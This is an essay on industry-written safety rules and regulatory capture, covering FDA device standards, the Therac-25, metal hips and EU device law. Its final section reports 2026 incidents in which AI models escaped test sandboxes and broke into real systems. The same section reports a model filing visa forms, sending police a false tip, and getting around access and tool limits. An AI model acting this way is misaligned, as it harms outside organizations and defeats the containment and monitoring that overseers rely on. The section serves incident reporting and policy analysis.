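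Class I covers simple products such as tongue depressors, for which general rules on labelling, registration and factory practice are enough. Class III covers the riskiest devices, such as heart valves, whose makers must show the FDA evidence of safety and effectiveness before selling them. For the devices in between, such as syringes, hearing aids and X-ray machines, the law relied on FDA "performance standards", which could prescribe components and construction as well as performance.

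Under section 510(k), a manufacturer must notify the FDA at least 90 days before selling a new device. If the device is "substantially equivalent" to one on sale before the law passed, it can enter the market on the same terms. Congress meant this partly as a stopgap until the FDA had written its standards and reviewed the older Class III devices.

### No standards in fourteen years

The FDA finished no Class II performance standards between 1976 and 1990. By 1989 it had taken the first formal step for eleven devices and arranged for drafting to begin on one, a monitor that detects when a newborn stops breathing.

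The procedure was one reason. For each standard, the FDA had to publish five notices:

1. The first let manufacturers ask the agency to move the device to another class instead.
2. The second invited anyone to submit an existing standard or offer to write one.
3. The third accepted or rejected those offers.
4. The fourth proposed a text for comment.
5. The fifth issued the final standard.

A manufacturer could also demand a review by an advisory committee. Leflar compared the process unfavourably with the FDA's rule on the minimum peanut content of peanut butter, which had taken twelve years. Because of the second notice, the FDA also had to look for privately written standards before it could write its own, so industry documents might have supplied many of the standards even if the system had worked.

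Staffing was the other reason. The FDA estimated, from its experience with radiation-emitting products, that one standard took 40 staff-years to develop and 23 more each year to enforce. Standards for 1,100 types of device would have taken 44,000 staff-years to develop. The FDA's device and radiation bureaus together had 779 staff-years in 1983, so developing the standards would have occupied their entire staff for 56 years. Enforcing them all would have required more than thirty times as many staff. Leflar also cites an estimate by Congress's auditors that the job would take 120 years.

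Many of the 68 experts interviewed by GAO (1983), the congressional audit office, questioned the value of FDA standards for a large number of devices. Senator Gaylord Nelson had predicted in 1973 that products would change before anyone could finish standards for them. In 1981 President Reagan required agencies to show that the benefits of a new rule outweighed its costs, and the FDA then decided to consider alternatives, such as asking manufacturers to fix problems voluntarily, before starting any standard.

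Industry lobbying seems to explain little of the failure, since the FDA and the device makers wanted much the same change. At a 1984 hearing, the device makers' trade association argued that the law let the FDA choose which standards to write. The FDA's chief counsel replied that it did not, and the agency asked Congress for that discretion.

The FDA had already tried endorsing voluntary standards from private technical organizations. It adopted this policy in 1980, but industry and consumer groups objected, the agency's own lawyers advised against it, and the FDA withdrew the policy in 1985. The agency continued to use private standards less formally. For example, its inspectors' guide on condoms called for action when more than 0.4% of a batch leaked, and the FDA changed its defect criteria to follow a standard from the American Society for Testing and Materials.

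Meanwhile Class II devices faced little more than the Class I rules. Leflar's example is the esophageal obturator airway, a tube that ambulance crews used to ventilate unconscious patients. Critics said it could not keep most of them alive. The FDA argued that many devices without standards were causing no problems. A House subcommittee replied in 1983 that the agency had no effective system for finding out whether that was true. In 1986 congressional auditors estimated that the FDA learned of fewer than 1% of device injuries in hospitals.

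The trade magazine MD+DI later credited the FDA with finishing one standard, for infant apnea monitors. The Code of Federal Regulations contains no standard for those monitors, but it has one for electrode lead wires and patient cables. The FDA issued that standard in 1997, after children had died when someone plugged the wires attached to them into mains electricity. The wires and cables must pass a test taken from a clause in a standard of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), a private body.

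### From writing standards to recognising them

Congress responded by removing the duty. The Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990 replaced mandatory standards for Class II devices with "special controls", such as guidelines, patient registries and monitoring after sale, which the FDA had to impose only where it thought them necessary. The U.S. Code's *Performance standards* now requires a standard only if the Secretary of Health and Human Services determines that a device needs one. The 1990 law also replaced the five notices with the usual notice and comment.

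In 1997, a year after telling all agencies to prefer consensus standards, Congress let the FDA recognise a national or international body's standard by publishing a notice, which is quicker than making a rule. A manufacturer may then submit a declaration that its device conforms to the standard in place of some of its test data. Recognition does not make a standard compulsory, since a manufacturer may prove safety another way, but in practice few firms have a reason to devise a test that the FDA's reviewers have never seen.

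The FDA, which once could not finish one standard in fourteen years, now recognises well over a thousand. It publishes changes a few times a year, most recently in Recognition Lists 065 and 066. According to In Compliance's *FDA Updates Recognized Standards List* (2026), the February list made 31 additions and more than 75 modifications. One addition, Arnett (2026) reports, concerns cybersecurity for devices that use machine learning.

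The FDA can also recognise only part of a standard. In May 2026, according to the consultancy Freyr Solutions (2026), it recognised a new edition of the main standard on the biological safety of device materials, but excluded a clause on estimating biological risk and a phrase about consumer products. Rejecting a clause takes far less staff time than writing one, and the agency can still accept the rest.

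The membership of these committees varies by organisation. The Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), which writes many of the American standards, draws its committee members from manufacturers, hospitals, universities and government, and prints their names and employers in the standard. Under the usual American test of balance, no single interest should hold more than a third of the seats on a safety committee. At the IEC and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), national bodies vote, and the published text does not name the experts who drafted it. Many of those experts work for manufacturers, which can pay for years of meetings. FDA staff sit on both kinds of committee, so the FDA helps write some of the standards it recognises.

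### From the Therac-25 to IEC 62304

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation machine for treating cancer, made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited. Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave six patients in the United States and Canada massive overdoses, and several died. In one Texas case the intended dose was 180 rads, and later estimates of the actual dose ranged from 16,500 to 25,000 rads. The machine had reached the American market through a 510(k) notification, on the basis that it was equivalent to earlier machines.

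Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed the causes from court documents and correspondence. If an operator corrected a typing mistake quickly enough, the software could miss the change and fire the high-current beam without the hardware that spreads it. The manufacturer had reused some code from older models but removed the hardware interlocks that had hidden similar errors in one of them.

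In 1991 the FDA issued guidance telling its reviewers what to look for in computer-controlled devices. In 2001 AAMI published SW68, a software development standard that drew on a general, non-medical one. SW68 became the basis for IEC 62304, which appeared in 2006, 21 years after the first Therac-25 overdose, and which the FDA later recognised. The table compares the requirements of IEC 62304 with Leveson and Turner's findings.

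| Therac-25 | IEC 62304, first edition |
|---|---|
| The safety analysis put the chance of the computer choosing the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without justification | When classifying the software, the manufacturer must assume that it will fail |
| One person wrote the software, with little documentation | Written requirements and design, with more detail where a failure could injure or kill |
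| Old code carried over without enough scrutiny | The manufacturer must identify earlier software that lacks adequate development records and consider how it could fail |
| Interlocks removed | A hardware safeguard can move software to a lower safety class, which reduces the paperwork |
| The manufacturer repeatedly doubted reports of overdoses | A documented process for investigating every problem report |

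The correspondence is close, but it doesn't prove that one came from the other. By 2001 any competent software engineer would have asked for most of these things, so "shared practice" may be the right label for several rows. Other evidence also supported the same requirements. The FDA examined 3,140 device recalls from 1992 to 1998 and attributed 242 of them to software. In 192 of those, the manufacturer had introduced the fault while changing the software after its first release, and IEC 62304 has a whole section on maintenance.

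IEC 62304 sets no threshold for how reliable software must be or how much of the code tests must cover. The manufacturer classifies its own software, chooses its own methods, and documents what it did. This makes the standard a performance rule, like the 1992 process safety rule for chemical plants, and it depends just as much on somebody checking the documents.

### ISO 13485 becomes the FDA's quality rule

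Firms can choose whether to follow a standard that the FDA recognizes, but in 2026 the agency made one private standard mandatory by including it in its quality rules, which govern how every device maker designs, manufactures and corrects its products. The 1996 version of those rules added design controls, which Congress had authorized in 1990 after the FDA estimated that design problems caused 44% of recalls between 1983 and 1988.

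The new Quality Management System Regulation incorporates ISO 13485:2016, the international standard that many other countries already used. The FDA published the final rule on 2 February 2024, and it took effect on 2 February 2026. The FDA had proposed giving firms one year to prepare, but extended this to two after industry comments. But it also ended an exemption that had kept inspectors from seeing firms' internal audit reports and management reviews. The agency added its own requirements on records and labelling, and its definitions prevail where they conflict with ISO's.

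The FDA wrote its 1996 rule to match ISO's general quality standard and an early draft of ISO 13485. The new rule replaces that text with ISO text that government staff helped write, so it would be hard to sort the wording into public and private by tracing its origins. The new rule covers only the 2016 edition of ISO 13485.

### Recalls and the 510(k) route

Without standards or reviews of older Class III devices, the 510(k) notification became the main route to market. The FDA told Congress in 1987 that a full review took 1,200 staff hours and a 510(k) about 20. The agency also let manufacturers claim equivalence to a newer device that had itself claimed equivalence to an older one, and so on back to 1976. According to the Institute of Medicine, the agency found only 1% to 4% of notifications not equivalent in every year from 1976 to 2009. Even among devices with new technological features,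 it found 99.5% equivalent in the cases it decided from 2005 to 2007.

*Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process* (Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen, 2011) examined the 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 that the FDA placed in its most serious category. Of the recalled devices, 80 (71%) had come through 510(k), the lighter route, and 21 (19%) through full review. The lighter route therefore let through devices that could kill, but since the vast majority of devices take it, these figures don't show that it was worse per device.

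*Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) followed about 28,000 devices that the FDA had cleared through 510(k) and 310 that it had approved after full review between 2008 and 2017. Manufacturers recalled about 11% of the 510(k) devices and 27% of the fully reviewed ones. The riskiest devices have to go through full review, so the higher recall rate does not mean that full review is harmful. For the same reason, the comparison is weak evidence of what would have happened if the FDA had reviewed the 510(k) devices more thoroughly.

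Comparing devices within the 510(k) route avoids this problem. In *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations*, Kadakia, Dhruva and colleagues (2023) examined 156 devices cleared through the 510(k) route that had the most serious kind of recall between 2017 and 2021. Of the 127 whose earlier devices could be identified, 56 (44%) had claimed equivalence to a device that also had such a recall. The recalled devices were 6.4 times as likely as matched controls to have done so. Similar products may share hazards, but the finding fits the obvious weakness of judging a device by its similarity to an earlier one.

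In 2011 the Institute of Medicine concluded that the 510(k) process could not become a test of safety and effectiveness as long as the legal standard was equivalence. It advised the FDA to design a replacement instead of modifying the process. The committee said it was not calling devices already on the market unsafe, and it accepted that long clinical use gives some confidence in older ones. The FDA, which had commissioned the report, kept the process. Pilot argued in *Stifling Medical Device Innovation*, a paper from the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, that critics had misunderstood why Congress designed the process as it did, and that the FDA was already demanding so much evidence that reviews had become slow and unpredictable.

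The recall studies did not record whether a device met a recognised standard, so they can't be used to judge industry-written standards. Artificial hips had two problems, one caused by the statute and the other by the standard. The statute makes the FDA compare a new device with an older one, called the predicate, even if nobody ever tested the older one properly. The standard's test missed how the hips would fail, and a test with that fault would mislead reviewers on either route.

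### Metal hips and the walking test

Most artificial hips have a metal or ceramic ball that turns in a plastic cup. The plastic wears down, so manufacturers in the 2000s promoted metal cups, often with larger balls that were less likely to dislocate. DePuy, a Johnson & Johnson company, recalled its metal-cup ASR hips in August 2010, after about 93,000 patients had received them. British registry data showed that about one in eight patients needed another operation within five years.

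The FDA had cleared the American version of the metal-on-metal hip through 510(k), without a clinical trial. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traced its claimed equivalence back through 95 devices, including designs that surgeons had abandoned because they failed too often. This could happen because the FDA had put metal-on-metal hips in Class III in 1987 but did not issue a rule requiring full review of them until 2016. Leflar had counted only six such rules for about 150 types of Class III device by 1989.

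The standard laboratory test for artificial hips also gave misleading results. ISO 14242 specifies a machine that loads and turns the joint as walking does, typically for five million steps. When the cup was well positioned, metal-on-metal joints wore far less than metal-on-plastic ones. Larger balls were expected to wear even less because they keep a film of fluid between the surfaces.

Metal-on-metal hips with larger balls failed more often in patients. Smith, Dieppe and colleagues (2012), in *Failure Rates of Stemmed Metal-on-Metal Hip Replacements*, analysed more than 400,000 hip replacements in the registry for England and Wales, about 31,000 of them metal-on-metal. They estimated that 6.1% of younger women with a 46 mm metal ball in a metal cup would need another operation within five years, compared with 1.6% of those with a 28 mm metal ball in a plastic cup. Surgeons did not assign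 the implants at random, but the difference is large, and the failure rate rose with ball size.

The machine had not predicted this for several reasons. Surgeons cannot place every cup at the ideal angle, and when a cup is too steep, the ball presses on its edge, breaks the fluid film and scrapes off metal. The ASR's shallow cup left little room for error. The debris is made of tiny cobalt and chromium particles, which can destroy the surrounding tissue even when the total weight lost is low. In some designs, corrosion where the ball fits onto the stem also released metal, and a test of the bearing surfaces isn't designed to examine that joint.

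The standard test simulated walking and missed the way these implants failed. In 2018, eight years after the recall, ISO published a test in which the ball loads the edge of the cup. The gap seems to reflect ignorance more than lobbying, since walking was reasonable to simulate for metal on plastic. The standard also did not stop DePuy from testing steeper cups. But a reviewer who accepted good results on the walking test as evidence for a new combination of materials was relying on experience with metal on plastic. Patient registries in Australia and Britain exposed the problem, and the United States had no national equivalent when the FDA cleared the ASR.

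### The European sequel

European device law gave private standards a formal role earlier than American law did. It sets general safety requirements, and a manufacturer that follows a harmonised standard (a European standard that the Commission requested and then listed in the EU's Official Journal) is presumed to comply with them. For riskier devices, the manufacturer chooses and pays a private certification company, called a notified body, to check its design file and quality system.

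In March 2010 French inspectors discovered that the company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) had been filling breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. Several hundred thousand women worldwide had received PIP implants. A British review in 2012 found them two to six times as likely to rupture as other brands. TÜV Rheinland, the German notified body, had audited PIP for years, but it announced its visits, and PIP hid the evidence and showed auditors records for the approved gel. A better test method in the standard would not have helped, because PIP was not making the product it had described.

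EU Regulation 2017/745, which has applied since May 2021, concentrated on inspection. Notified bodies must make unannounced visits at least once every five years and test samples. This binding interval is longer than the three years the Commission recommended in 2013.

Article 9 of the same regulation lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself where no harmonised standard exists, where the existing ones are insufficient, or where there is a public health concern. It must first consult a group of national regulators. Manufacturers must follow these specifications or justify an alternative that is at least as safe and effective. Unlike the FDA in 1976, the Commission has no duty to cover every type of device, and it has used the power sparingly. In 2020 it set rules for hospitals that reprocess single-use devices, and in 2022 for products without a medical purpose, such as coloured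 contact lenses.

The most detailed examples come from the parallel regulation on laboratory tests. The Commission's 2022 specifications for HIV screening require a manufacturer to run its test on at least 5,000 samples from unselected blood donors, and the test must return a correct negative result for at least 99.5% of the uninfected ones. The EU first adopted largely the same figures twenty years earlier, for a short list of tests where an error could spread infection through the blood supply. For a list that short, a public authority has been able to write the thresholds and keep them up to date.

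## Telling capture from the use of expertise

The walking test for artificial hips seems to have missed the failures of metal joints because its writers did not foresee them. German banks, by contrast, reported lower default risk when a low estimate saved them capital. Both rules protected people less than they appeared to, but the remedies differ. A committee that lacks knowledge needs better evidence, such as a patient registry. A firm that gains from a low figure needs someone else to check or set it. Some industry-written rules are good standards, so industry authorship alone does not show capture, but an appeal to expertise does not rule it out either, as the banks show.

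### Theories of capture

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. He expected industries to prefer control over who may enter to a subsidy, because a subsidy attracts new firms that share it. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938.

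He also tested the idea on state weight limits for trucks in the early 1930s. Trucks threatened railways most on short hauls, so he predicted lower limits in states where rail hauls were short, and the data fit this prediction. The length of rail hauls, the number of farm trucks and the quality of the roads together explained about half of the variation in limits for four-wheeled trucks and a quarter for six-wheeled ones. The rules in Texas and Louisiana were more direct evidence. A truck there could carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains.

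The weak point in Stigler's argument is his general method for proving capture. He later wrote that "the truly intended effects should be deduced from the actual effects". The economist Roger Noll objected that nearly every rule makes somebody better off, so a search for winners will almost always find some.

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, quote both men and ask for much more proof. They want a claim of capture to state what the public interest was, in terms that evidence could contradict, and to show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest. The claim should also show that the industry acted on purpose, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move. Carpenter and Moss accept that this standard will miss some real cases, but they think false accusations are currently far more common. They also extend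 the idea beyond Stigler's barriers to entry to include what they call corrosive capture, in which firms get rules weakened, left unenforced or repealed. They consider this the more common kind in recent decades.

They also distinguish weak capture, which leaves a rule still worth having, from strong capture, which leaves the public better off without it. Suppose a rule would prevent $100 million of harm a year at a cost of $60 million, a net gain of $40 million. Capture is weak if industry's changes reduce that gain by $25 million, and strong if they reduce it by $50 million. Because the test compares the distortion with the original gain, a distortion of only $6 million would be strong capture if the original gain were $5 million. A weakly captured rule is worth repairing, though Stigler and many who followed him treated capture as a reason to deregulate. Even a strongly captured rule may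 call for replacement rather than repeal if firms made it too lenient.

Wendy Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, describes how firms can dominate a rulemaking through the information they submit. US law requires an agency to consider everything people submit during a rulemaking and sets no limit on volume or complexity, so firms can keep sending letters, data, comments and petitions. Groups with less money stop reading and drop out, and the agency's remaining critics all come from one side. Wagner argues that this can happen even when regulators are determined to resist, and even when firms are not trying to manipulate anyone. Carpenter and Moss's definition would not count the unintended version as capture, although the rule might be just as weak.

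Firms may not supply their expertise mainly through public comments. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, found that business commenters on 40 federal AI dockets supplied less evidence than other commenters, after adjusting for comment length. Their data do not cover what firms supplied in meetings.

James Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, examines what regulators take for granted. He argues that they trust people they see as part of their own group, defer to people of higher status, and listen to people in their social circle. Laboratory experiments support these mechanisms but don't show how important they are inside agencies. In one experiment, players in a bargaining game offered more money to people labelled "stars" after a trivia quiz, although the labels were effectively random. Kwak also describes a 2010 visit to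 a large financial institution by staff setting up the new consumer finance bureau. An executive mistook someone in the room for one of the visitors. "No, I'm one of you," the person replied, and named the bank regulator that employed them.

Such influence is very hard to prove because officials always have other reasons for their beliefs, as Kwak (2016) fully concedes in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*. His account is therefore more useful for suggesting where to look for capture than for judging a particular rule.

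### Four questions to ask of a rule

Applying these theories to a single rule means asking who wrote the text, whether industry's changes loosened or tightened it, what it would have said without industry's influence, and whether outcomes were worse.

A text trace, together with committee membership lists and any drafts in the agency's correspondence, shows who wrote a rule. The findings should identify who wrote which provisions and, as with the vinyl chloride limit, who held the evidence behind each number. Industry authorship is a reason to ask the other questions, but they are still worth asking when industry did not write the text.

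Whether a change loosened a rule depends on what the rule is compared with. OSHA's final process safety rule for chemical plants was looser than its proposal but stricter than what most plants were doing. Both comparisons are useful, as is a comparison with the recommendations of a body that has no stake in the rule, such as NIOSH's exposure limits. Evidence of loosening must come from the binding text. Tran and colleagues describe a study by Love of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, in which about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to that text. Agencies often cited comments and then rejected them, particularly comments from well-resourced groups.

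The hardest question is what the regulator would have done without lobbying. Cary Coglianese points out in The Regulatory Review's *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture* that anyone can observe lobbying, but that its influence is the difference between what the regulator did and that alternative. Because no one can observe the alternative, the best substitutes are drafts from before the agency met the industry, rules on the same subject in other countries or states, recommendations by accident investigators, and the statute. Carpenter suggested in ProMarket, an economics publication at the University of Chicago, that one way to define the public interest is by what Congress enacted and the courts upheld.

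These comparisons sometimes clear the industry. David Moss and Jonathan Decker found no evidence that broadcasters improperly influenced the Federal Radio Commission's 1927 refusal to widen the broadcast band, which writers have commonly attributed to existing stations that wanted to keep out rivals. Every major interest group, including listeners and radio manufacturers, supported the decision, so the Commission would probably have made it anyway. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, report a more mixed result for the Minerals Management Service, which regulated offshore drilling at the time of the Deepwater Horizon explosion. Special interests affected that agency, but Christopher Carrigan found that pro-industry pressure also came from voters and from legislators who had given the agency potentially incompatible aims.

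Accident counts, default rates and recalls can help show a rule's effects if someone can compare similar firms under different rules. A bad outcome alone is weak evidence of capture, because a sensible policy can precede an unlucky disaster. Kwak makes this point about the financial crisis, but doubts that the crisis was just bad luck. A rule's costs also matter. In Coglianese's example, an industry persuades a regulator to impose billions of dollars in costs instead of tens of billions. If the higher costs would have been grossly out of proportion to the benefits, industry pressure may have improved the rule.

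If industry text made a rule stricter and nothing suggests that outcomes suffered, the agency used expertise. If firms loosened the rule and outcomes suffered, industry influence did harm. Calling that harm capture also requires evidence that firms sought the change knowing it would benefit them and harm the public. A request in a docket proves that a firm wanted a longer deadline, but not that it knew the deadline was dangerous. Private documents such as the 1959 Dow letter on vinyl chloride come closer to proving such knowledge, but they rarely become public without a lawsuit. Without evidence on outcomes, one should conclude only that industry influenced the rule.

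### The three industries compared

The table applies the questions to the process safety rule, banks' own models of loan risk, and the private standards the FDA recognises. It does not cover everything else those industries lobbied for.

| | Chemicals | Finance | Medical devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the text? | Industry consultants supplied the structure; OSHA, Congress and unions added to it | Supervisors wrote the formula; banks supplied the estimates that went into it | Private committees of manufacturers, hospitals, academics and officials |
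| Looser or tighter? | Looser than the proposal, stricter than common practice | Looser for most safe-looking loans | Tighter than the gap that the standards filled |
| What otherwise? | Probably a similar structure with shorter intervals | Fixed weights, or models with tighter limits | Probably few or no standards |
| Did outcomes suffer? | Unknown; nobody has a consistent accident count | Banks held too little capital against these loans; effect on the crisis unclear | Patients were harmed where tests missed hazards; overall effect unknown |
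| Verdict | Mostly expertise, with industry influence on some intervals | Probably weak capture | Dependence on private expertise, with little sign of capture |
| How sure? | Fairly sure about the text, unsure about harm | Very sure that estimates ran low, only moderately sure of capture | Fairly sure overall, unsure about individual standards |

The verdict on finance is the most open to dispute. Behn and colleagues, who found the low estimates in Germany, reported no evidence of capture. A bank that understates its risk is exploiting a rule, whereas capture concerns how the rule came to allow that. The evidence for capture is that banks' associations campaigned for models and the Basel Committee moved towards them. The evidence against it is that the Committee refused full credit models and that fixed weights had real faults. If there was capture, it was weak, because banks using models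 still had to hold substantial capital, which was very likely better than no capital rule.

The FDA and the medical device manufacturers' association both wanted Congress to drop the FDA's duty to write standards. Under Kwak's theory, this agreement would suggest a shared outlook, but the FDA's lack of staff explains its position well enough.

A case can remain unresolved even when three of the questions have good answers. The authorship and direction of the swaps push-out repeal are well documented, as is the alternative (the statute already in force), but nobody can measure the repeal's effect on outcomes because no bank ever had to meet the push-out's main requirement.

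### Cases that strain the test

Standards written by an industry can be stricter than its practice. The clearest example is API's Recommended Practice 75, which made the offshore rule stricter than the regulator's proposal and which the government used against API's lobbying position. That is a good use of expertise. The case would look different if a trade association had written a moderately strict code to head off a stricter rule, so the comparison must include the rule that would probably have been adopted otherwise, as well as current practice.

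Strict rules can also shut out small rivals. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), a post on the Conversable Economist blog, summarises the economist Sam Peltzman's view that a rule may protect the public on balance and still reduce competition. His examples are the FDA's requirement to prove that drugs work, which large firms can afford more easily, and the Dodd-Frank reforms, whose costs he blames for the exit of many smaller banks. Some economists have gone further and inferred that large firms want such rules. W. Kip Viscusi noticed that large textile firms stopped asking for changes to OSHA's cotton dust rule once they had complied, and presumed that they valued the barrier against newcomers.

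Carpenter and Moss reply that a rule may survive because of inertia, the many vetoes in American politics or public support. They add that large firms can gain an advantage in the FDA's reviews of drugs and devices without having captured the agency. Politics doesn't always favour large firms, either. Stigler reported that the 1959 oil import quotas equalled 11.4% of daily input for the smallest refineries and 3.8% for the largest, because small firms have more influence in politics than in the market.

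The better evidence is who asked for the expensive provision and whether a cheaper one would have protected people equally well. Several large companies supported OSHA's process safety rule, which the agency expected to cut profits more at small establishments. Nobody has produced a document showing that this was their reason, and workers at small plants also need protection from explosions.

When an agency never writes a rule, there is no text to trace, so a researcher has to use a recommendation or a statute to judge what the agency would otherwise have done. The Chemical Safety Board asked OSHA in 2002 to cover more reactive chemicals, and OSHA has still not proposed to do so. Kwak's example rests on a statute, which is a firmer benchmark. A 1994 law covered high-cost mortgages regardless of who made them, yet the Federal Reserve chose not to examine nonbank lenders for compliance with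 consumer protection rules. Even there, inaction alone does not show its cause. Coglianese notes that laziness, shortsightedness and incompetence can also produce policies that favour one side. To show corrosive capture, a researcher needs evidence that firms pressed for inaction, such as meeting logs, internal memos or records of budget fights.

A firm's own model can satisfy a rule while hiding risk. Tracing the rule's text to its source will miss this, because the government may have written every word. In 2004, the Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks use their own models and received new powers to oversee them in return. Kwak reports that it left those powers essentially unused. For rules like this, a study of who wrote the rule also has to ask who supplies the numbers each day. Those numbers can be checked against something the firm doesn't control, such as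 another bank's estimate for the same borrower or the losses that followed.

### The case for relying on industry

The case for letting industry supply the text rests on three premises, and each is partly true.

Regulators may depend on firms because firms know the technology better than regulators do. An EPA official quoted by Wagner and colleagues favoured working closely with industry to avoid writing ridiculous rules when "we don't fully understand what the hell we are regulating". *Corrupt or Collaborative*, published by the investment profession's own association, CFA Institute, also describes some dependence on firms as necessary because they have more information than regulators or clients.

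This is a good argument for getting the firms' data, but not for letting them choose the threshold, which also depends on how much risk the public should bear and at what cost. An agency can demand information without accepting a draft, as EPA did with its formal requests before the air-toxics proposals. Firms are also rarely the only source of information. Patient registries revealed the problems with the metal hips, and supervisors could learn about a bank's estimate from a rival lender. Firms may even withhold the most important facts, as with vinyl chloride. *Law Proofing the Future (2026)* argues that officials who recognise their own ignorance about AI turn to the dominant technology companies, which have a stake in the outcome.

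*Firms are more likely to obey workable rules.* Chemical firms reasonably objected to an OSHA proposal that would have bound them to conflicting codes, since a rule can't protect people if firms can't follow it. An agency that accepts sound corrections is also less likely to lose in court.

But a firm can easily obey a rule that requires little. Members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's own code, did not cut toxic emissions faster than other firms. Industry support does not guarantee compliance either, as BP's record at Texas City showed, and concessions do not reliably prevent lawsuits. One EPA official said "it was literally a pleasure working with those people" about a trade association that had sued over a rule the official helped develop. An agency should therefore ask for evidence that a provision is unworkable, such as trial results or the experience of firms that already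 meet it, and then inspect firms for compliance.

The strongest premise is that the alternative is no rule. The FDA's early device standards and the 2023 bank capital proposal both came to nothing. The political scientist Nolan McCarty has shown with a theoretical model that, when a subject is complex enough, relying on a self-interested industry can serve the public better than either banning the activity or leaving it unregulated. According to Moss and Carpenter, a weakly captured rule still produces a net benefit.

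The premise holds only in particular circumstances, however, and firms sometimes help create them by lobbying against an agency's budget or suing over its rules. Moss and Carpenter warn against treating complexity as a trap, and cite American drug regulation as a field where regulation itself produces the information that overcomes the problem. A government can also write its own thresholds for a short list of products, as the EU does for some laboratory tests, or remove the option of having no rule, as Congress did for chemical plants in 1990.

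Accepting industry's text has a drawback even when the only alternative is having no rule. The text becomes the starting point for every later argument, and agencies seldom have time to reopen it. Most of OSHA's 1971 workplace exposure limits were still in force more than four decades later.

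## What was written after the AI agent incidents of 2026

The evidence on chemical plants, bank capital and artificial hips built up over decades. The documents that followed the AI agent incidents of 2026 are at most a few months old, so nobody can yet measure what they have done for safety. Their wording is easier to study, because the US government published the main one and much of the earlier guidance it cites. (Federal documents now use "super intelligence", or SI, where most people write AI.)

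### From Hugging Face to the visa forms

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. They escaped through a previously unknown software flaw, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*.

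Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, then searched its own records. On 30 July it reported that Claude models had reached the internet during cybersecurity tests and gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth case, from January. The same evaluation partner had built all four tests. Claude had been working on the understanding that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet.

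Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts of test sessions and missed the set that contained the January case. The company then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. Anthropic therefore relied on its own model to find misconduct by its own models, though no team of people could have read that many transcripts.

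Other developers disclosed similar cases. In *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, Johnson (2026) names Google and Meta among the companies whose models escaped from tests and broke into real organizations or websites. He reports that many of the developers' researchers think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the summer. That estimate doesn't necessarily contradict Anthropic's count of four, since the total depends on how serious an escape has to be to be counted.

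The cases that came out in October were different. On 8 October Anthropic told the State Department that a model under test had submitted one visa application in May and 19 in August through the department's public website. A department official said the department had processed none of them and the model had not compromised any department systems (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). An Anthropic model also sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder.

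Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published the next day, describes four kinds of such behaviour. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on one of its tools. Anthropic considered these cases much less severe than the earlier break-ins and described their real-world impact as minimal. It did not name the organizations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

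Most of what the public knows about these incidents comes from the companies whose models caused them. After the Texas City explosion, by contrast, the Chemical Safety Board investigated BP and published its own account. The news site CyberScoop has reported on a bill that would create a federal body to investigate AI-driven hacks.

### The White House demand

The White House answered Anthropic's disclosure on 9 October. Its Super Intelligence Force, a task force whose co-chairs include the head of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), told all AI companies in a statement to Axios that they must disclose incidents involving their models "immediately", repair the harm, cooperate with law enforcement and prevent a repeat. It said the process "is not optional".

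In its statement, the task force did not define an incident, say how many hours "immediately" allows, or name the office that should receive the report. It cited no statute and, as Curi and colleagues point out, did not explain what would happen to a company that failed to comply. Anthropic had found the visa applications in late September and told the State Department on 8 October, but nobody can tell from the statement whether that was quick enough.

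The task force mentioned a memorandum of understanding that President Trump had secured with the leading developers. If it contains a promise to report incidents, that promise applies only to the companies that signed it, and courts usually do not enforce such memoranda. The government has other ways to apply pressure. The FTC can act against deceptive business practices, so a company that publicly promised to disclose incidents and then hid one might face a case under existing law. The Commerce Department had also shown in June that it could use export controls to take a model off the market.

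### The ten practices

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) includes notification in a list of voluntary measures. NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote it. It came out on 16 October, one week after the White House called notification mandatory and 87 days after OpenAI's disclosure. The emergency drilling rule of 2010 took about twice as long.

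| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Readiness of the organization and its staff |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity; 4. Checking and securing the monitors |
| Respond | 5. Collecting, keeping and analysing evidence; 6. Mitigating and shutting down unwanted activity |
| Recover | 7. Verifying and strengthening containment before agents resume |
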